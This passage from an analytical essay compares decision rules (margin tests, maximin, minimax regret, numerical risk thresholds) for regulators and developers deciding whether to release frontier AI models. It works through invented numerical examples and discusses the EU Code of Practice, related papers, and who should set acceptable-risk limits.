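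| Benefit of release | Break-even risk | Margin test | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.0005 | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| $2 billion | 0.002 | Hold | Hold | Release |
| $3 billion | 0.003 | Hold | Release | Release |

In the middle row, releasing is $0.5 billion worse than holding if the risk is 0.0025, and holding is $1.9 billion worse than releasing if it is 0.0001. The developer therefore releases under minimax regret, but release is not allowed under the margin test. In the bottom row, releasing is better than holding at every value in the interval, so a developer would release under all four rules, but release is still not allowed under the test.

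The test can also be too lenient. Suppose another model's risk lies between 0.0002 and 0.0008, and its release would bring only $0.1 billion in benefits. The model passes the test, even though releasing it is worse than holding it back for every risk value in the interval.

A regulator might still prefer a fixed limit. Developers can easily exaggerate a model's benefits, and a limit that rises with the claimed benefit would reward them for doing so. The regulator can also take benefits into account once, when it sets the limit for a whole class of models. This works reasonably well if the models in the class bring similar benefits.

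The Code doesn't say whether to calculate the margin by multiplying the worst cases for its three kinds of uncertainty or by treating the errors as independent. With the figures from the earlier example of an attack by a model, the first method gives a margin of 27 and the second gives about 6.7. To meet a limit of 0.001, the estimate must be below 0.000037 with the larger margin and below 0.00015 with the smaller one.

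The Code's reference to past accuracy suggests one way to choose a margin. If the true risk was no more than four times the estimate in 19 of 20 earlier assessments, a developer could defend a safety margin of a factor of four. But there are almost no earlier assessments of catastrophic risk that anyone can check.

One advantage of a margin is that it gives developers a reason to gather better evidence. If further tests in the main example left the estimate at 0.0005 but narrowed the interval to a factor of less than 2, the model would pass. The margin also tempts developers to report intervals that are too narrow, so someone else has to check them.

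### Limits on risk itself

The Code defines its tiers mainly by capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should also set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

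Other industries already set numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Many industries also use a middle zone, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An operator may therefore have to add a safeguard that costs more than the expected harm it prevents. If "grossly disproportionate" means, say, more than three times the benefit, the operator must spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of expected harm.

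Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. As an invented example, suppose the risk threshold is a 0.001 chance per year of a successful biological attack, 20 groups a year would try one with a model's help, and safeguards stop 90% of them. If the model gives each remaining group a chance x of success, the yearly risk is about 20 × 0.1 × x, or 2x, so x can be at most 1 in 2,000. A safety margin of 5 lowers that to 1 in 10,000. The developer then has to work out which test results would indicate a model that capable, and those results become the capability threshold.

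The main argument for using a common measure of risk is consistency. Without one, a company could set its hacking threshold at a far more dangerous level than its biological one and not notice. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

The main argument against a strict risk threshold is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, so the estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. A company that can't change the threshold may also be tempted to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until the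 estimates improve.

Choosing a number for the risk threshold is also hard. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. A regulator that copied another industry could therefore justify a limit almost anywhere in that range.

The risk limit also has to match the range of harms it covers. US regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If an AI developer kept each of four risks just below 0.001, the total could be nearly 0.004. The Code requires a judgement about overall risk, but Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to add up harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination.

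### Building better estimates

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make risk estimates reliable enough for this purpose. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise companies for treating a model as risky above a capability threshold and safe below it, without giving probabilities. They propose using Bayesian networks, in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence which others. Analysts assign the starting probabilities, and an algorithm updates the whole network when new evidence arrives.

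Invented numbers for phishing, the subject of their case study, illustrate the method. Suppose a fraudulent email fools 5% of its targets if it is of expert quality and 1% otherwise. Experts think there is a 60% chance that an email from the model is of expert quality, so the expected share of targets fooled is 3.4%. Analysts can give the experts' opinion the weight of, say, 20 observations. If 76 of the next 80 emails tested are of expert quality, the 60% rises to (12 + 76)/(20 + 80), or 88%, and the expected share fooled rises to about 4.5%, which moves the model from below a 4% limit to above it.

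The 4.5% is an average over everything the analysts are unsure about, so comparing it with a limit is closer to expected utility than to a margin test. To add a margin, the analysts would need the range of results the network gives when its uncertain inputs vary.

Another method, described by Ziosi and colleagues, starts from benchmark scores. Analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate how each would go without AI, and use benchmark scores to judge how much a model would help. They then combine the steps into an overall estimate. The study of nine cybercrime scenarios mentioned earlier used this approach. Its main weakness is that converting a score into a probability of real success still depends on expert judgement, however precise the score is.

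No method can assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team regularly write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, while separate insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

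If analysts count only past events, a type of catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the expected loss. Suppose the underwriters instead give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $100 billion, and another a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $1 trillion. Together they add $0.2 billion a year. Spelling out every step of a scenario can also reduce exaggerated fears, because the scenario may then look less likely. Some events will still go unimagined, though, and a safety margin based on the known scenarios may not be large enough to cover them.

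Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions, arguing that it handles high uncertainty, effects on public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. This is a good reason to distrust a single precise answer, but setting a risk limit still involves weighing costs against benefits. A regulator that accepts a 0.001 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe accepts an expected loss of $1 billion, which makes sense only if releases usually bring at least that much benefit. It is better to state that comparison openly, even if the figures are rough.

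### When maximin is reasonable for a regulator

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers should use maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst case, when a new technology poses a real but unquantified risk of catastrophe. Tokson was replying to critics who say governments should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can calculate them. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that maximin is the right rule, since the other rules can take uncertain risks seriously too. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its likely damage to innovation outweighed the harms from AI, a comparison that maximin doesn't allow.

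In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) gives a more limited defence. Knightian uncertainty means that people know what could happen but can't assign probabilities to it. Sunstein thinks the pure form is rare. Regulators can often at least say that a risk is between, for example, 1% and 5%, and a range may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing the exact benefits.

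For the remaining cases, Sunstein builds on Rawls's conditions for maximin and on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who used them to defend a version of the precautionary principle. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. One objection is that the conditions make the argument trivial, because anyone would avoid a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. Sunstein largely agrees, and points out that real precautions often require large sacrifices. Ruling out the worst AI scenarios, for example, could mean losing very large gains in health and income.

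Economists including Harsanyi objected to Rawls that maximin assumes unlimited aversion to risk. Sunstein gives this objection less weight, again because maximin is meant for cases without usable probabilities. But he accepts that the objection regains some force when a regulator knows that the chance of disaster lies in a low range.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks the regulator could reasonably allow it if a $10 million loss is not very important.

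A regulator using minimax regret would also allow the technology here, because wrongly allowing it costs $10 million and wrongly banning it costs $2 billion. If the possible loss were $1 trillion instead, the regulator would ban it under either minimax regret or Sunstein's questions. Sunstein's approach is less mechanical, because a regulator can treat some losses, such as mass deaths, as worse than their dollar value.

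A regulator that always followed maximin could also run out of money. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other serious hazards with up to a 90% chance of happening. If it pays to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have no money left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

On this view, maximin can justify safeguards with small downsides more easily than a ban. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons remove part of a terrible worst case and have few downsides. Holding back a model that could speed up medical research might sacrifice large benefits. Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise.

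### When every option is dangerous

Precautions can create uncertain risks of their own, which Sunstein lists among the serious problems with trying to remove the worst case. Critics of the precautionary principle go further, arguing that if it forbids any action that might lead to catastrophe, it can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Suppose releasing a model good at finding software flaws carries a 0.0012 risk of catastrophe from misuse. Holding it back carries a 0.0015 risk, because attackers will exploit flaws that the model would have helped defenders fix. If the developer may not choose any option with a risk above 0.001, it can neither release the model nor hold it back.

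Maximin avoids this problem because it ranks the options and never rules them all out. If these figures were each option's worst case, a developer using maximin would release the model. The Code would still require the developer to hold it back, even though releasing it is safer, because Measure 4.2 covers only risks "stemming from the model". The 0.0012 risk from release would therefore count without being compared with the 0.0015 risk from holding the model back.

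One solution is to limit the increase in risk instead of the total. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. In the example, releasing the model lowers the risk by 0.0003, so it passes. But the result depends on what the developer compares its model with. If each new model may add 0.0005 to the risk left by the previous one, ten releases can add 0.005 without any breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could build up unnoticed in this way.

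An option that avoids both dangers is often better. The Code's examples of safeguards include access for vetted users, so a developer could give defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Who should choose the rule

People affected by a release can disagree about it even if they use the same rule and the same evidence, because they don't share the gains and losses equally. Suppose a release brings $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, divided as follows:

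| Group | Benefit | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.3 billion | $100 billion | 0.003 |
| Users | $0.7 billion | $200 billion | 0.0035 |
| Everyone else | $0 | $700 billion | 0 |
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.001 |

Because the developer can't lose more than it owns, it bears only a tenth of the loss, but it receives almost a third of the benefit. With the interval from 0.0001 to 0.0025, it releases the model even under maximin, because the upper end is below its break-even probability of 0.003. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would hold the model back under maximin or minimax regret, and people who don't use the model would never want it released. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it follows the most cautious rule and still take risks that society would reject, because it applies the rule only to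 its own losses.

This is a strong argument against leaving the choice to developers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The Code instead lets developers choose their own tiers, criteria and margins, and the AI Office reviews the results.

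Regulators have weaknesses too. The public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for delaying a useful medicine, which may make them too cautious. They also know less about the models than developers do. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay technical staff much more. A catastrophe could also harm people anywhere in the world, most of whom have no say over European regulators.

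A sensible division of labour would leave the value judgements to public bodies and the measurements to people with access to the models. After consulting the public, as US nuclear regulators have done when setting risk limits, a regulator would set the limit and the confidence level for the margin before seeing any results. Developers would estimate the risk, and outside assessors would check the estimate and the width of its range. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a rule that gives the result they want.
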